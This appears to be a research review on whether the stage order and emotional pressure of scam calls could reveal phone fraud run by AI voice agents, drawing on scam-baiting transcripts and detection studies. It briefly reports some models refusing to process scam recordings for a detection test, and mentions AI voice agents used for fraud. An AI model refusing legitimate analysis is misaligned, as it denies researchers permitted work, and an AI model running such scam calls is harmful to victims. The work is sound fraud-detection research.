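# Can the stages of a scam script reveal a phone fraud run by an AI voice agent?

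## Staged phone scams and callers built on language models

Voice phishing, or vishing, is fraud committed by phone to obtain money, credentials or access. Americans reported losing $1.1 billion to phone fraud in 2025, according to the Federal Trade Commission figures in *Robocalls*, by Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues (2026). The median loss was $1,835, the highest for any method of contacting victims. Text messages had the second-highest, at $1,000.

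This invented call follows the usual stages. A woman answers the phone, and a polite man greets her by name and says he works for her bank. He tells her that someone has been trying to empty her account. He then instructs her to stay on the line, open her banking app and tell him what she sees. Finally, he asks her to move her savings to another account, which he describes as safe.

A stage is a part of a call that serves one purpose. The man's call has four stages: greeting, problem, instructions and request for money. The stage sequence is the order in which they occur. If the man was working from a prepared plan of what to say and in what order, he had a script. Pressure markers are signs, in words or voice, that a caller is using fear, anger, urgency or warmth to gain compliance. For example, the man may have sounded alarmed or insisted that the money would be gone within the hour. A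 stage signature is a stage sequence, with or without pressure markers, that someone uses as evidence that a call is fraudulent.

Victims seldom record their calls, so much of what researchers know about the order of a scam's stages comes from scam-baiters, who knowingly play the victim and often record and publish the call. In *An analysis of scam baiting calls*, Wood, Kepkowski and colleagues (2023) found that the stages in such recordings follow consistent sequences.

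Analysts partly decide for themselves where one stage of a scam ends and the next begins. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), a study of scam warnings based on language models, divides a phone scam into five stages drawn from real voice phishing cases. *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (Lee, Sul and colleagues, 2026) uses six "tactics": initial contact, trust building, psychological pressure, information gathering, financial exploitation and evasion (keeping the victim away from family, bank or police). It treats pressure as a separate step, although fear or urgency can run through a whole call. When two language models labelled the scammers' remarks with these tactics, they agreed almost perfectly, at 0.94 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Two people who relabelled a sample reached only 0.69, which is respectable but means that two careful readers would put a fair number of remarks in different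 stages.

### How a voice agent works

A voice agent is software that holds a spoken conversation, using a language model to generate what it says. In the older design, a speech recogniser turns the person's words into text, the language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. Newer systems use a single model that takes in sound and produces sound.

*Scalable Context Orchestration for Serving LLMs Over Voice* (2026) describes the loop that a conversation with an AI voice agent follows. The software first detects that the person has stopped speaking. It then gives the model the system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever set up the agent), the conversation so far, and the person's latest remark. The model replies, the person answers, and the loop starts again without requiring a list of stages.

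In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) tested honest agents that negotiate freight rates with trucking companies. Every agent started with the same instructions, trip details and four tools, which are functions the model can call during the conversation. A program took the trucker's part, using 47 recorded lines for five scenarios of eight turns each. In 34 of the 40 turns, the line was fixed in advance. In the other six, simple rules picked a recording based on what the agent had just said.

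The trucker's side of those calls follows a fixed script with a few branches, so the order of its lines is known in advance. The agent had a role, some facts and a goal, but no script. Nobody told it which of the five truckers it would face, and the order of its remarks emerged turn by turn. A human scammer reading from a sheet is closer to the trucker recordings, though unlike them he can improvise when the victim goes off topic.

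A model given only a role and a goal might still follow the familiar order of a scam. Its training text probably contains many service calls and descriptions of fraud, and it is awkward to ask for a payment before explaining what the payment is for. But the model might equally skip the explanation with a trusting listener and return to it repeatedly with a wary one, so its architecture does not determine the order of the stages.

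The order can also come from outside the model. An operator can write the steps into the instructions, so that the model follows a human's script, or ordinary program code can impose an order. In the freight experiment, one tool checked each price before the agent offered it. The tool rejected any amount above 21,000 pesos, a ceiling that only it could access, and any offer that broke a rule about shrinking concessions. So if an AI caller moves from greeting to problem to payment, the recording alone will not show whether the model arrived at that order by itself.

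Voice agents also make mistakes that could disrupt the sequence of stages. People say "ok" or "uh-huh" while someone else is talking to show that they are listening. In the freight tests, both three-program systems sometimes took such an "ok" for consent and recorded a deal, one in 3 of 15 calls and the other in 2 of 15, while the single speech model never did. The numbers are small and the calls had nothing to do with fraud, but they show that an agent can jump to the last stage of a conversation because it misunderstood an "ok", which a human caller would be less likely to do.

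### Fraud detection and machine detection

Whether a suspicious call is fraudulent and whether the caller is a machine are separate questions, and answering one does not answer the other. Earlier in 2026, a hacker stole the personal data of more than six million people from the Dutch telecoms company Odido. *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data* (Whittaker, 2026) describes how the hacker used a phone call to a customer support agent and a phishing page that captured the agent's credentials. The caller was human, but other frauds use machines, such as the voice agents posing as Apple Support in The Hacker News' *Fake Apple Support AI Calls Target Stolen-Device Owners for Passcodes* (2026).

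Many machine callers are honest, including the freight negotiator. Altwlkany and colleagues point out that robocalls, which the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) defines as calls made with an autodialer or containing a prerecorded or artificial voice, include notices of school closures and public safety warnings. In October 2026 the commission was considering a request to loosen its rules on political robocalls, including those with AI-generated voices, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). The FCC's earlier proposal, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), would have made callers disclose that a call is AI-generated while clearing the way for good uses, such as helping people with disabilities to use the phone. Such a disclosure would let people know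 that a caller is a machine, but not whether it is lying about the bank account.

The methods differ as well, because the signs that a caller is a machine may have nothing to do with what it talks about. Detecting synthetic voices is a research field of its own, and *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) reviews it. In *FEND*, Kumar, Agrawal and Sachdeva (2026) examined 1,000 calls placed by their company's voice agents. A live person answered 48.1% of them and another AI answered 6.9%. Such AI answers come mainly from phone assistants that screen unknown callers, so the machine being detected here usually works for the person who received the call.

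Kumar and colleagues identified these assistants from the timing of the first turn, without using the words. People pause to think and breathe, while synthetic speech has shorter gaps. Given one AI and one human picked at random, the timing model ranked them correctly about 95% of the time. At a threshold that would mislabel about 5% of people, it identified 77% of the AIs. The result is narrow because only 62 of the 481 people who answered said enough at the start for the comparison, and the AIs seem to have come from a single screening product. But the method would work the same way on an AI used for fraud as on a legitimate one.

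Response time is a similar clue. In human conversation, the most common gap between speakers is under 200 milliseconds. The freight agents typically took 2.4 to 3.1 seconds to give a substantive answer, even without a telephone network. A fraudulent agent built from the same parts would presumably be about as slow.

A stage signature can indicate fraud, but not whether the caller is a human or an AI, since both can produce the same one. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested listeners on recordings of two men and two synthetic voices delivering the same four scam openings, once calmly and once urgently. The 22 listeners judged all 16 clips and identified the speaker correctly 37.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human. The study was small and its clips lasted only 10 to 15 seconds, so it does not establish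 how well people would do over a whole call. Its design matters more here because the wording was identical within each human and AI pair, so a detector that used only wording and order would have to give both clips the same verdict. Both kinds of speaker could also deliver the lines urgently. However, the researchers wrote the scripts, so the experiment does not show what a model would say if it chose its own words.

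A stage signature alone therefore cannot show that an AI is behind a fraud, but it might still reveal the fraud when an AI is making the call, which would be useful enough.

### Three claims

For stage signatures to help against AI-run fraud, three things have to be true:

1. AI callers go through the same stages as human scammers.
2. Those stages separate fraudulent calls from honest ones.
3. They do so before the harm is done.

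If AI callers followed a different but equally regular order of stages from human scammers, someone could build a new signature from recordings of them. Whether the stages are the same still matters because most existing recordings are of humans, and a detector built on those will work on AI callers only as far as they resemble human ones.

Separating fraud from honest calls looks harder to measure and is probably harder to achieve. A real bank employee who rings about a suspicious payment also greets the customer, explains a problem and gives instructions. A utility company chasing a bill even asks for money. Participants in the *SCRIPTMIND* experiment learned beforehand that they might see either a phone scam or a genuine notice from a public prosecutor's office, which illustrates how similar the two can be. Any detector will wrongly flag some honest calls, but one that relies on the greeting,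 problem and instructions could flag a very large share of them (a high false positive rate). The request at the end, for a password or a transfer to a stranger's account, is much stronger evidence of fraud.

This makes timing difficult, because the most telling stage may also be the one that does the damage. Lee and colleagues distinguish two harms, the loss of information and the loss of money, and count each as beginning with the scammer's first attempt to get it. By that standard, a warning triggered by a request for a password is already late, although the victim may still refuse. There is also little time for an earlier warning, because the scam calls in their collection average only 6.3 turns by the scammer. Of those calls, 86% reach the information stage. A detector that waits for the full sequence would miss calls that skip steps. About 36% of the calls that reach the demand for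 money never pass through information gathering, and fake kidnappings go almost straight to payment.

Direct evidence on the three claims together is missing, because no published study appears to have run a stage model built from human scam calls on recorded calls by AI agents, with or without honest calls mixed in. Lee and colleagues studied a similar subject, using 5,645 calls written by a language model and voiced by speech software. But no agent in those calls was talking to a real person, and every call was known to be a scam from the start. They try to identify which harm a scam is heading for, and leave separating scams from honest calls to an earlier system.

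Other kinds of evidence must be used instead. Recordings of human scammers show which stages there are and how regularly they follow one another, but they involve no machine callers. Reasoning about what a fraud requires can help identify the stages any caller would have to keep; for example, nobody can collect a payment without somehow telling the victim to pay. Simulations between language models use one model as the scammer and usually another as the victim, so it is uncertain how closely the conversations resemble calls to people. Experiments and criminal cases in which voice agents phoned real people provide more direct evidence, but as Bhatti and colleagues observe, research on automated scams has mostly measured whether the attack succeeds, how it gets past a model's safeguards and what it costs. Tests of detectors help show how well fraud can be separated from honest calls, if they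 include honest calls that resemble scams. Call screening in use has to handle ordinary phone traffic, where most calls are honest and even a low false positive rate can produce many needless warnings.

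## The order of a scam call in scam-baiting recordings

Wood and colleagues at Macquarie University in Australia began their study as groundwork for chatbots that pose as gullible victims. Such a bot needs to identify the scam and how far the scammer has got, so the team set out to map the calls. They used recordings that scam-baiters had posted on YouTube.

The researchers collected 825 videos and discarded about 60% of them because they contained no real conversation with a scammer, or only short, disconnected pieces of one. That left 341 transcripts, covering about 90 hours of talk. All but 11 came from six channels, and one of them, Boda Scambaits, supplied 129. The average call had about 91 remarks, roughly half of them the scammer's, and the longest had 242.

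A commercial service transcribed the recordings. The team then corrected the speaker labels by hand, removed the hosts' introductions and asides to viewers, and ended each transcript where the baiter reveals the trick. Because the baiters were acting, the analysis covers only the scammers' 15,234 remarks.

Nearly all the calls fall into four kinds of scam. In the 138 social security calls, the scammer poses as a government officer and says that investigators have linked the victim's social security number to drug smuggling or money laundering. In the 110 refund calls, the scammer starts by claiming that someone has placed an expensive order on the victim's online shopping account. In the 63 support calls, the scammer claims that hackers have broken into the victim's computer. In the 25 reward calls, the scammer offers a gift or voucher and asks for a small fee. The team set aside five calls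 of other kinds.

The paper gives the number of social security calls as both 138 and 140, and the number of reward calls as both 25 and 23, though either pair fits the total of 341 calls. One table lists the total length as 179 hours, twice the sum of the seconds in the same table. These errors do not affect the stages.

### From remarks to stages

To find out what each remark was about, Wood and colleagues first sorted the scammers' remarks into 50 topics with a topic model, a program that groups texts by their wording and meaning without categories set in advance. Two of the researchers then read 15 examples of each topic and wrote a short description of it. In one topic, the scammer connects the victim's name to an abandoned car in Texas with blood and drugs inside. Others are spelling out a web address letter by letter and sending the victim to a nearby shop for gift cards. Most topics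 made sense, but six mixed separate meanings and two had no clear meaning.

They then kept only the strongest topic for each remark, which turned a call into a sequence of numbers from 0 to 49. This loses a lot of information. For example, a remark that both threatens the victim and asks for a bank balance counts as only one of the two.

The second step was to look for stages behind the numbers using a hidden Markov model, which treats the numbers as the output of states that can't be observed directly. Here the states are the candidate stages. Each state has emission probabilities, the chances that a remark made in that state will belong to each of the 50 topics. Transition probabilities are the chances that the scammer's next remark will come from the same state or from any of the others.

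In the model for refund scams, the state that Wood and colleagues named the greeting produces the topic for opening a refund or support scam 23% of the time and general introductions 22% of the time. The state they named browser instructions produces dictated web addresses 30% of the time and talk of TeamViewer, a program for controlling a computer remotely, 24% of the time. TeamViewer also accounts for 15% of the remarks in the state for downloading and installing, so a remark about it could belong to either state. It more likely belongs to browser instructions if it follows several dictated web addresses, and to downloading and installing if the remarks around it are about where to click.

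For a path through the states s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, and the topics t₁, t₂, t₃ that go with them, the joint probability is

P = start(s₁) × emit(s₁, t₁) × move(s₁, s₂) × emit(s₂, t₂) × move(s₂, s₃) × emit(s₃, t₃) × …

Here "start" is the probability that a call opens in a given state, "emit" is an emission probability and "move" is a transition probability. Fitting the model means adjusting these probabilities to make the real calls as likely as possible, counting every path of states that could have produced them. The procedure can get stuck on a mediocre answer, so the researchers ran it 50 times from random starting points and kept the best result.

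The software derived the stages and their order from the calls, but the researchers chose the number of states, guided by how well models of different sizes fitted calls held back from training. They chose 11 for social security scams, nine for refunds, seven for support and five for rewards. For support and rewards, models with four and three states respectively fitted slightly better, but the researchers preferred the larger ones because their diagrams were more informative.

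Such a model captures order in a limited sense, because the next state depends only on the present one. When the scammer asks for money, the model has no record of whether he has explained the problem yet. It contains only a set of likely steps from one stage to the next. These steps are also infrequent. Wood and colleagues drew a link between two refund states only if its probability was at least 0.021, a cut-off they calculated from the average chance of staying in the same state. The cut-off implies that this chance is about 83%, so a refund scammer typically stays in a stage for around six remarks.

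### The usual order and its variations

Three of the four models have the same broad sequence: a greeting, an explanation of the problem, instructions and an attempt to take money. In a refund scam, the scammer introduces himself and describes the suspicious order. He asks what device the victim is using, dictates a web address and talks the victim through installing remote-control software. Finally, he discusses the options for cancelling, the victim's bank account and the payment, for instance by wire transfer or gift card. The reward-scam model did not separate the stages clearly, probably because it was based on so few calls.

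The researchers grouped the states under the four headings themselves, and some states fit only loosely. In the refund state that they interpreted as the explanation of the problem, the most common topic is payment (buying gift cards or bonds to keep money safe), with 13% of remarks. Talk of hackers is second, with 9%.

Two of the social security model's 11 states can come between the greeting and the problem: one in which the scammer asks for identity details, and one in which he has the victim write down a case number. Wood and colleagues reproduce one such call with its states marked. The scammer answers as the Social Security Administration about a minute into the video. He asks for a date of birth 42 seconds later, and for the social security number within another half-minute. He doesn't turn to the legal charges until three and a half minutes after his greeting, and the abandoned car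 comes up nearly two minutes after that.

This scammer asks for the social security number before he says what the problem is, so a warning system that waited for a greeting followed by a problem would probably be too late to protect the number, though it might still save the victim's money.

Social security scammers also transfer the victim to a supposed supervisor, which that model treats as a separate state. Wood and colleagues suspect that a "senior agent" adds authority and that the transfer brings in more experienced scammers for the payment. Many of the scammers ask roughly how much the victim has in the bank, and the researchers believe the answer helps them decide which victims to transfer. The transfer makes the sequence harder to track because the new speaker has to introduce himself. General introductions make up 10% of the remarks in the supervisor state, so what looks like the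 start of a call may come in the middle of one.

In the social security, refund and support models, the state for casual chat is unexpectedly linked to a state about payment. The scammer may be befriending the victim when he most needs their trust, or distracting them from the money. But the baiter may equally be changing the subject to avoid paying. Wood and colleagues think both happen, and the two are hard to tell apart in the recordings.

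Some scams also stretch over several calls and days, so the two people in a recording may already know each other when it starts. Macquarie University's *Tricks used by phone scammers exposed in new study*, an earlier account of the project, describes the scripts as containing multiple paths, which is a better description than a single sequence. Most of the paths share the four stages.

### How reliably people and software can place a remark

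To test the stages, Wood and colleagues picked one transcript of each scam type at random, 188 remarks in all. Three of them assigned every remark to a stage, and they compared their majority choice with the model's. For the tracking test, they imitated a live call by using a text classifier to identify the current stage from everything the scammer had said up to a given remark. In the table below, agreement scores again run from 0 to 1, and the figures in brackets are what random guessing would achieve.

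| Scam type | Calls | Stages | Agreement among people | Agreement of model with people | Exact stage tracked | Exact or neighbouring stage tracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social security | 138 | 11 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 54% (9%) | 81% (28%) |
| Refund | 110 | 9 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 59% (11%) | 83% (34%) |
| Support | 63 | 7 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 47% (14%) | 70% (43%) |
| Reward | 25 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 50% (20%) | 91% (60%) |

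The agreement scores are decent for the three larger groups, but each is based on a single call. The three readers also worked from the model's list of stages and could give a second choice where they were unsure. The test therefore shows that people who know the list can apply it with moderate consistency, but not whether readers who hadn't seen it would have divided the calls the same way.

The classifier identified the right stage 54% of the time, which is far better than guessing among 11 stages. But guessing is an easy baseline to beat. The classifier's input included the time in the video at which each remark began, and greetings come early while payments come late. A program given only those times might also have done well, but the researchers did not test one.

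The looser score also accepts the stage before or after the right one. Since stages often last for several remarks, a prediction that counts as correct can be several remarks ahead of or behind the call. Reward scams have the highest score, 91%, mainly because they have only five stages and guessing already gets 60%. A useful warning may depend on telling neighbouring stages apart. A tracker that confuses the last instructions with the first request for payment would still score well, but its warning could come after the victim had agreed to pay.

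The answers used to score the classifier were also produced by the hidden Markov model, not by a person. The model used the whole transcript, while the classifier had only the call so far, so some of the errors may come from lacking information that no live system could have. Others may be cases where the classifier was right and the model wrong.

### The missing honest calls

Wood and colleagues did not run any of this on honest calls. Their software distinguished the four scams with scores of 85% to 95% on the scammer's first remark alone and 92% to 98% after five or six, but they assumed that each call was a scam. They argue that this is not a limitation, because other tools already detect scam calls. That is fair if the aim is a chatbot that plays the victim, but if the stages are to serve as evidence of fraud, the comparison with honest calls matters most.

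They do propose an alarm as future work. Software could follow a conversation and sound a warning when it has a high probability under one of the scam models. A probability of this kind means little by itself, however. Each new remark multiplies the total by another number below one, so long calls always come out less probable than short ones. And a genuine computer help line might score about as well as a fake one. The usual remedy is to compare two models:

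ratio = P(call under the scam model) ÷ P(call under a model of honest calls)

A high ratio would mean the call is more typical of scams than of honest business. Building the second model would require recordings of honest calls, ideally from the bank fraud departments and help lines that scammers imitate. The study included no such recordings.

The same gap weakens the inference that the scammers read from scripts. The models fitted held-out calls about as well as the training calls, so the patterns are not accidents of a few recordings. But a hidden Markov model fitted to honest service calls would have states and transitions too. The researchers' close reading supports the idea of scripts, as do repeated odd details such as the car in Texas, which two scammers would be unlikely to invent separately. The broad order is weaker evidence, because anyone who phones about a problem will probably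 introduce themselves before giving instructions.

### What scam-baiting changes

These recordings are valuable mainly because the scammers were really trying to steal money, at least until they realised they were talking to a scam-baiter. The distortions come mostly from the scam-baiters. *Scambaiting as Entrepreneurial Digilantism* (Angheluta, 2025), a doctoral thesis based on more than 5,000 YouTube videos and six million comments, describes scam-baiting as a performance for two audiences. The scam-baiter has to convince the scammer that the victim is real and also entertain the viewers, whose attention brings in money.

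A call in which the scammer hangs up after 40 seconds makes a poor video, so scam-baiters have little reason to post it. Wood and colleagues narrowed the selection further by looking for long, coherent conversations. They think the baiters' selection probably did more good than harm, since it weeds out calls in which the scammer quickly saw through the act. That may be right for their purpose, but software that screens real calls would also have to handle short and clumsy attempts, and the collection provides little evidence about those.

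Editing can create an order that never occurred. If a baiter cuts ten minutes of waiting or joins two calls into one video, the model treats the remarks on either side of the cut as consecutive. The team split joined calls where they found them, but acknowledge that some edits remain. Transcription also adds errors, because scammer and baiter often talk over each other and the software usually attributes everything to one of them.

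Baiters also seem to talk more than a cooperative victim would. In the support calls, they spoke about 82,800 words to the scammers' 70,400. For *Dial One for Scam* (2016), Miramirkhani, Starov and Nikiforakis phoned 60 technical support scammers, pretended to know little about computers and followed instructions exactly. In five transcribed calls, the scammers averaged 1,367 words and the researchers 530. Five calls are very few, and the researchers were acting too, but the difference between the two sets of calls is large enough to suggest that baiters change the conversation a good deal.

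Scam-baiters change the end of the call most. According to Wood and colleagues, they tend to play the ideal victim at first and then lead the scammer astray as the call goes on, sometimes into long stretches of random chat. Many of the transcripts also stop before the later stages. As a result, the late states in the models are more weakly linked and cover a looser mixture of topics. This is a problem for fraud detection, because the recordings are most trustworthy for the greeting and the explanation, which honest callers share, and least trustworthy for the request for money, which would reveal the fraud.

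Scammers also did not place all of these calls. In several of the greetings that Wood and colleagues quote, the scammer thanks the other person for calling or asks how he can help, so the baiter must have dialled the number. A scammer who calls someone unexpectedly has to explain who he is and why he is calling, so his opening may look quite different to a detector.

All the scam types in the collection are from the United States, and the channels favour particular types. Boda Scambaits, for example, published a large share of the social security calls, so a model of that scam partly reflects which scammers the channel chose to call. Wood and colleagues also tried a single model for all the scams and found it much harder to interpret than the separate ones, so a detector would probably need a new model for each new type of scam.

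### The order in other recordings

The 60 calls in *Dial One for Scam* are the closest check on the support scams, and they partly contradict the usual order, in which the installation instructions follow the explanation. The scammers first got remote access to the computer, so the installation instructions came before most of the explanation. They then tried to prove that the computer was infected, most often by showing the victim a list of stopped Windows services, which is normal on a healthy machine. On average, they named a price 17 minutes into the call.

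This is partly because the researchers took the numbers from web pages that flood the screen with false virus alerts. A real victim would call because of such a page, so the problem stage would already have begun on the screen, where a phone that monitored only the conversation would miss it.

In a few of the calls, the scammers gave the price in the second or third minute, before the diagnosis, so money came up before the main instructions and the main explanation. A detector that relies on the standard sequence might miss these calls, although the early mention of money should make them easier to catch by other means. The researchers ended most calls soon after hearing the price, so their recordings, like the baiters', contain little about the payment itself.

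Their calls provide some independent evidence that scammers use scripts. In 62% of the calls, the researchers could hear other people in the background, often using the same phrases about security and malware that the scammer had just used. Colleagues in a call centre might pick up each other's phrases without a written script, but that would also make their calls similar.

Recordings of real attempts on the public are harder to find. *A Pragmatic Study on the Identity Construction of Deceptive Telecom Discourse* (Fan and Dou, 2024) analysed 20 fraud calls, mostly ones that official Chinese anti-fraud accounts had shared on a video platform. It found that the calls moved from a beginning to a problem, a solution and a closing. The problems ranged from a police investigation to a damaged parcel, and the solutions from visiting a police station to downloading an unknown app. This order is close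 to the American one, although the language and the scams were different and the people recorded were not performing for an audience.

The agreement is encouraging but only qualitative. Fan and Dou do not count how many of the 20 calls went through all four parts, and the accounts presumably chose clear examples to teach the public. The closings they describe also come after the victim has seen through the fraud. Some fraudsters then hung up, which could happen at any stage, while others dropped the act, and one invited the victim to join the business. A call that ends when the victim becomes suspicious contains only the first part of the sequence, so a detector could not rely on the rest being present.

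Carter (2023), in *Confirm Not Command*, examined telephone frauds on actual victims and divided them differently. In her account, the fraudster establishes a relationship, grooms the victim and sets up an expectation that the victim will follow through, all without causing alarm. These steps could happen at the same time as the greeting, problem and instructions, since they describe what the fraudster is doing to the victim rather than what the conversation is about. A topic model would have difficulty finding them, because a remark that builds trust can be about a parcel, the weather or a bank account.

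Victims' reports far outnumber recordings. *PreScam* (2026) draws 11,573 cases from 177,989 reports to the Better Business Bureau's Scam Tracker, a US website where people describe scams. It divides each case into an initial contact, an engagement and a termination, and divides the engagement into rounds of action by scammer and victim. The cases cover 20 kinds of scam and are not limited to the phone.

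It cannot confirm the order, however, because the researchers imposed the three stages on every case. Their selection also favoured longer scams. They first identified 25,402 conversations, then dropped almost half for having fewer than two rounds of engagement. Reports also often lack the dialogue and the way the caller spoke. In *Honeypot for Phone Fraud Detection*, LSCM, a Hong Kong research centre, gives this as a reason for building its own decoy phone system. A victim may remember the threat and the payment but forget which of several requests came first.

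Criminologists use crime script analysis to order the steps of an offence, but it usually covers more than the conversation. The Australian Institute of Criminology's review of such work, *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet through crime scripts*, found that different internet frauds share three elements: communicating with the victim, recruiting people who help the fraud along, and using money mules, who move the proceeds through their accounts. Everything in a scam call falls under the first. The method could help banks or police interrupt a fraud outside the call, but at this level of detail a listener cannot use it to tell which stage a call has reached.

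The most direct evidence that fraudsters plan the order comes from their own documents. *Warning*, an article by the British consumer organisation Which?, describes a model script that the City of London Police let the organisation see. A gang selling worthless investments had used the script on nearly 200 people, who lost £7.5 million. *Fake it till you make it* (Asyalı and colleagues, 2026) studies manuals for "pig-butchering" scams, in which the scammer builds a relationship with the victim before taking the money. It also presents a model in stages, but for a fraud that takes longer than a single phone call.

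Seized scripts confirm that some fraudsters work from written plans, which recordings can only suggest. They don't show how closely a caller follows the script once the victim starts asking questions. To measure that, researchers would need both a script and recordings of the calls fraudsters made from it.

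## Emotional pressure in the same recordings

Wood and colleagues studied the emotional pressure in the calls as well as the order of the stages. Pressure could help a detector tell scammers from honest callers in the early stages that both share, since a bank employee explaining a problem has no reason to threaten the customer.

The researchers measured emotion with a publicly available text classifier trained on almost 20,000 human-labelled examples. It scores each remark for joy, sadness, anger, fear, disgust, surprise and neutral, and each score is roughly the probability that the emotion is present. For each stage in the hidden Markov models, the researchers averaged each emotion's scores across the scammers' remarks and compared that average with the emotion's median across all remarks.

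Most remarks in a phone call are fairly unemotional, so the median is probably low, and a few strongly worded remarks can lift a stage's score well above it. So a high score does not mean the scammer stays emotional throughout the stage. To interpret the high scores in social security scams, the researchers read the highest-scoring remarks.

| Emotion | Stages with high scores | Content of the highest-scoring remarks |
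|---|---|---|
| Anger | Introduction to the case, explanation of the procedure | Orders not to interrupt, threats to send the police |
| Fear | Questions about identity theft, all three stages that explain the case | Suggestions that criminals have used the victim's identity |
| Disgust | Detailed description of the case | The abandoned car with blood and drugs |
| Joy | Greeting, small talk | Thanks for calling |
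| Sadness | Small talk | Apologies, sympathy for a bereaved victim |

Disgust in the description of the case stands out most, while surprise and neutral scores hardly vary between stages. The joy in the greeting is mostly ordinary politeness, and a genuine help line's greeting would presumably score about the same.

These scores are not independent of the stages, because both come from the same words. Remarks about the car in Texas make up 36% of the stage with the high disgust score. In the introduction to the case, 16% of remarks belong to a topic that includes orders not to interrupt, and another 12% to a topic the researchers had labelled as anger or annoyance, so some anger was bound to appear in that stage. A detector that tracked the stages would probably gain less from the emotion scores than the pattern suggests.

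Some of the anger may also be part of the script. Before he reads the charges, the scammer in the call that Wood and colleagues reproduce asks the victim to please not interrupt, and promises a fair chance to speak afterwards. Another scammer might shout nearly the same words at a victim who had just interrupted him, and a transcript would barely show the difference.

The less expected result is that the scammers showed less emotion overall than the baiters, especially less surprise. Wood and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. The scammers were posing as officers or support technicians, who are supposed to sound serious, and seriousness adds to the caller's authority. The baiters were exaggerating to amuse their viewers and keep the scammers interested. If the second explanation accounts for most of the difference, the scammers seem calm only compared with people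 who were overacting. The study had no honest calls, so it cannot show whether scammers are more or less emotional than the people they imitate.

### Expressed and induced emotion

The emotion a caller expresses can differ from the emotion he tries to cause. A man who calmly says that the police have found blood in a car rented in the victim's name expresses very little emotion, but he may terrify the victim. If he shouts, he expresses anger to cause fear.

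The classifier mixes the emotion a speaker expresses with the emotion his words evoke. The threats probably express anger, real or acted. But the remarks about the car score high for disgust because they mention blood and drugs, and nothing suggests that the scammer sounded disgusted. Wood and colleagues likewise interpret the fear scores as a sign that the scammer wants to frighten the victim, not that he is afraid.

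This mixture is useful for fraud detection because the classifier uses only the words, so it can pick up a frightening story even when the caller tells it calmly. A detector of emotion in the voice might rate the calm man's call as harmless.

In *Vishing-Tactics-Bench*, Lee and colleagues define psychological pressure by its intended effect, counting any remark that induces fear or urgency or offers a benefit. In their model-written calls, 27% of the scammers' remarks meet that definition.

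*A Multilingual Behavioral Speech Dataset for Vishing and Social Engineering Detection* (Hmimou, Tabaa and colleagues, 2026) shows that people can find pressure in a call that has no emotional performance. Speech software read out 3,000 short calls in English, French and Arabic, half of them fraudulent. Each language had a single voice with fixed speed, pitch and volume, and the researchers used no controls for emotion. Three annotators labelled the calls for threat, urgency and emotional tone, with an agreement of 0.87. They had the transcripts as well as the sound, so the labels probably reflect the words more than the voice. The annotators were also not victims, and their labels do not show that a flat voice would frighten anyone.

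### Persuasion techniques

Wood and colleagues also looked for persuasion techniques, mainly by reading the transcripts. They used five categories from a phishing study by Ferreira, Coventry and Lenzini, and found clear examples of four.

- **Authority:** The scammer poses as an officer or an expert. He may also give a badge number or ask the victim to verify their identity, as a real institution would.
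- **Commitment:** The scammer asks whether the victim wants to fix the problem, then sets a series of small tasks, such as writing down a case number. Each makes it harder to back out. This category also includes offers of help, which can make the victim feel obliged to cooperate.
- **Liking:** The scammer makes friendly conversation, sometimes over several calls.
- **Distraction:** The scammer tells a story so gripping that the victim pays less attention to what he is asking for. It is usually frightening, but in reward scams it is a free gift.

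A single remark can combine several of these techniques. One scammer warned that the recording of the call could help or harm the victim in court, which the researchers classified as authority, distraction and commitment. They did not count how often each technique occurred, so the study cannot show which one scammers rely on most.

A scammer can use authority and commitment while expressing little or no emotion. A victim who writes down a case number when a polite officer asks is under pressure, although neither may sound upset. An emotion detector could miss these techniques even if it worked perfectly.

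The fifth category, social proof, is pointing out that other people are doing the same thing. Wood and colleagues found no significant role for it, although they cite an earlier study of vishing by Jones and colleagues that found it common. Its absence is probably a feature of the particular scams in the recordings, not of phone fraud in general. Some of the scammers tell the victim not to discuss the case with anyone, and a victim who believes they are under secret investigation is unlikely to care what other people do. A seller of fake investments would have more use for stories about satisfied customers.

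### What a transcript leaves out

Wood and colleagues acknowledge that a text classifier has no information about pitch, tone or accent. Their data do include the pace of speech. In the three larger groups of calls, the scammers averaged 2.4 to 2.6 words per second, close to the usual range of 2 to 2.5. They also tended to speak faster with baiters who spoke faster. They hurried victims in other ways, by talking over them and by offering a quick solution available only if the victim acted at once. A transcript records the offer but misses much of the talking over.

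Eren, Cheung and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* that much of a scammer's strategy depends on features such as intonation, stress and drawn-out vowels. They gave seven general-purpose models 50 scam calls and 50 honest calls from YouTube, once as audio and once as transcripts. But the models did slightly better with the transcripts. The average F1 score, which combines the share of scams caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.99 for text and 0.97 for audio.

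Most of that gap arose because some models refused to process recordings with profanity, police impersonation or extortion, and the researchers counted each refusal as a missed scam. They think shouting and an aggressive tone triggered the refusals. If so, the pressure was audible, but it made detection worse. Both scores are also close to perfect and come from only 100 calls, so the test cannot measure how much tone might add in harder cases.

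The Korean study *Identification of Voice Characteristics of Voice Phishing Criminals* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021) analysed recordings, released by South Korea's Financial Supervisory Service and other agencies, of 20 real scammers. Ten posed as prosecutors and ten offered loans. The researchers cut most recordings into four or five clips of about ten seconds each and measured pitch, loudness, speed and voice quality. They concluded that the false prosecutors mixed kindness with intimidation, while the loan scammers sounded kind but a little less serious.

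The measurements support this only weakly. The nine men who posed as prosecutors had an average pitch of 133 hertz, compared with 140 hertz for the nine male loan scammers, and the two ranges overlap heavily. Much also depends on the researchers' impressions. They interpreted one false prosecutor's voice, at 145 hertz and 63 decibels, as kind and another's, at 142 hertz and 62 decibels, as intimidating. They had no recordings of honest prosecutors or loan officers for comparison. The paper also gives identical figures for two callers' loudness, speed and voice quality.

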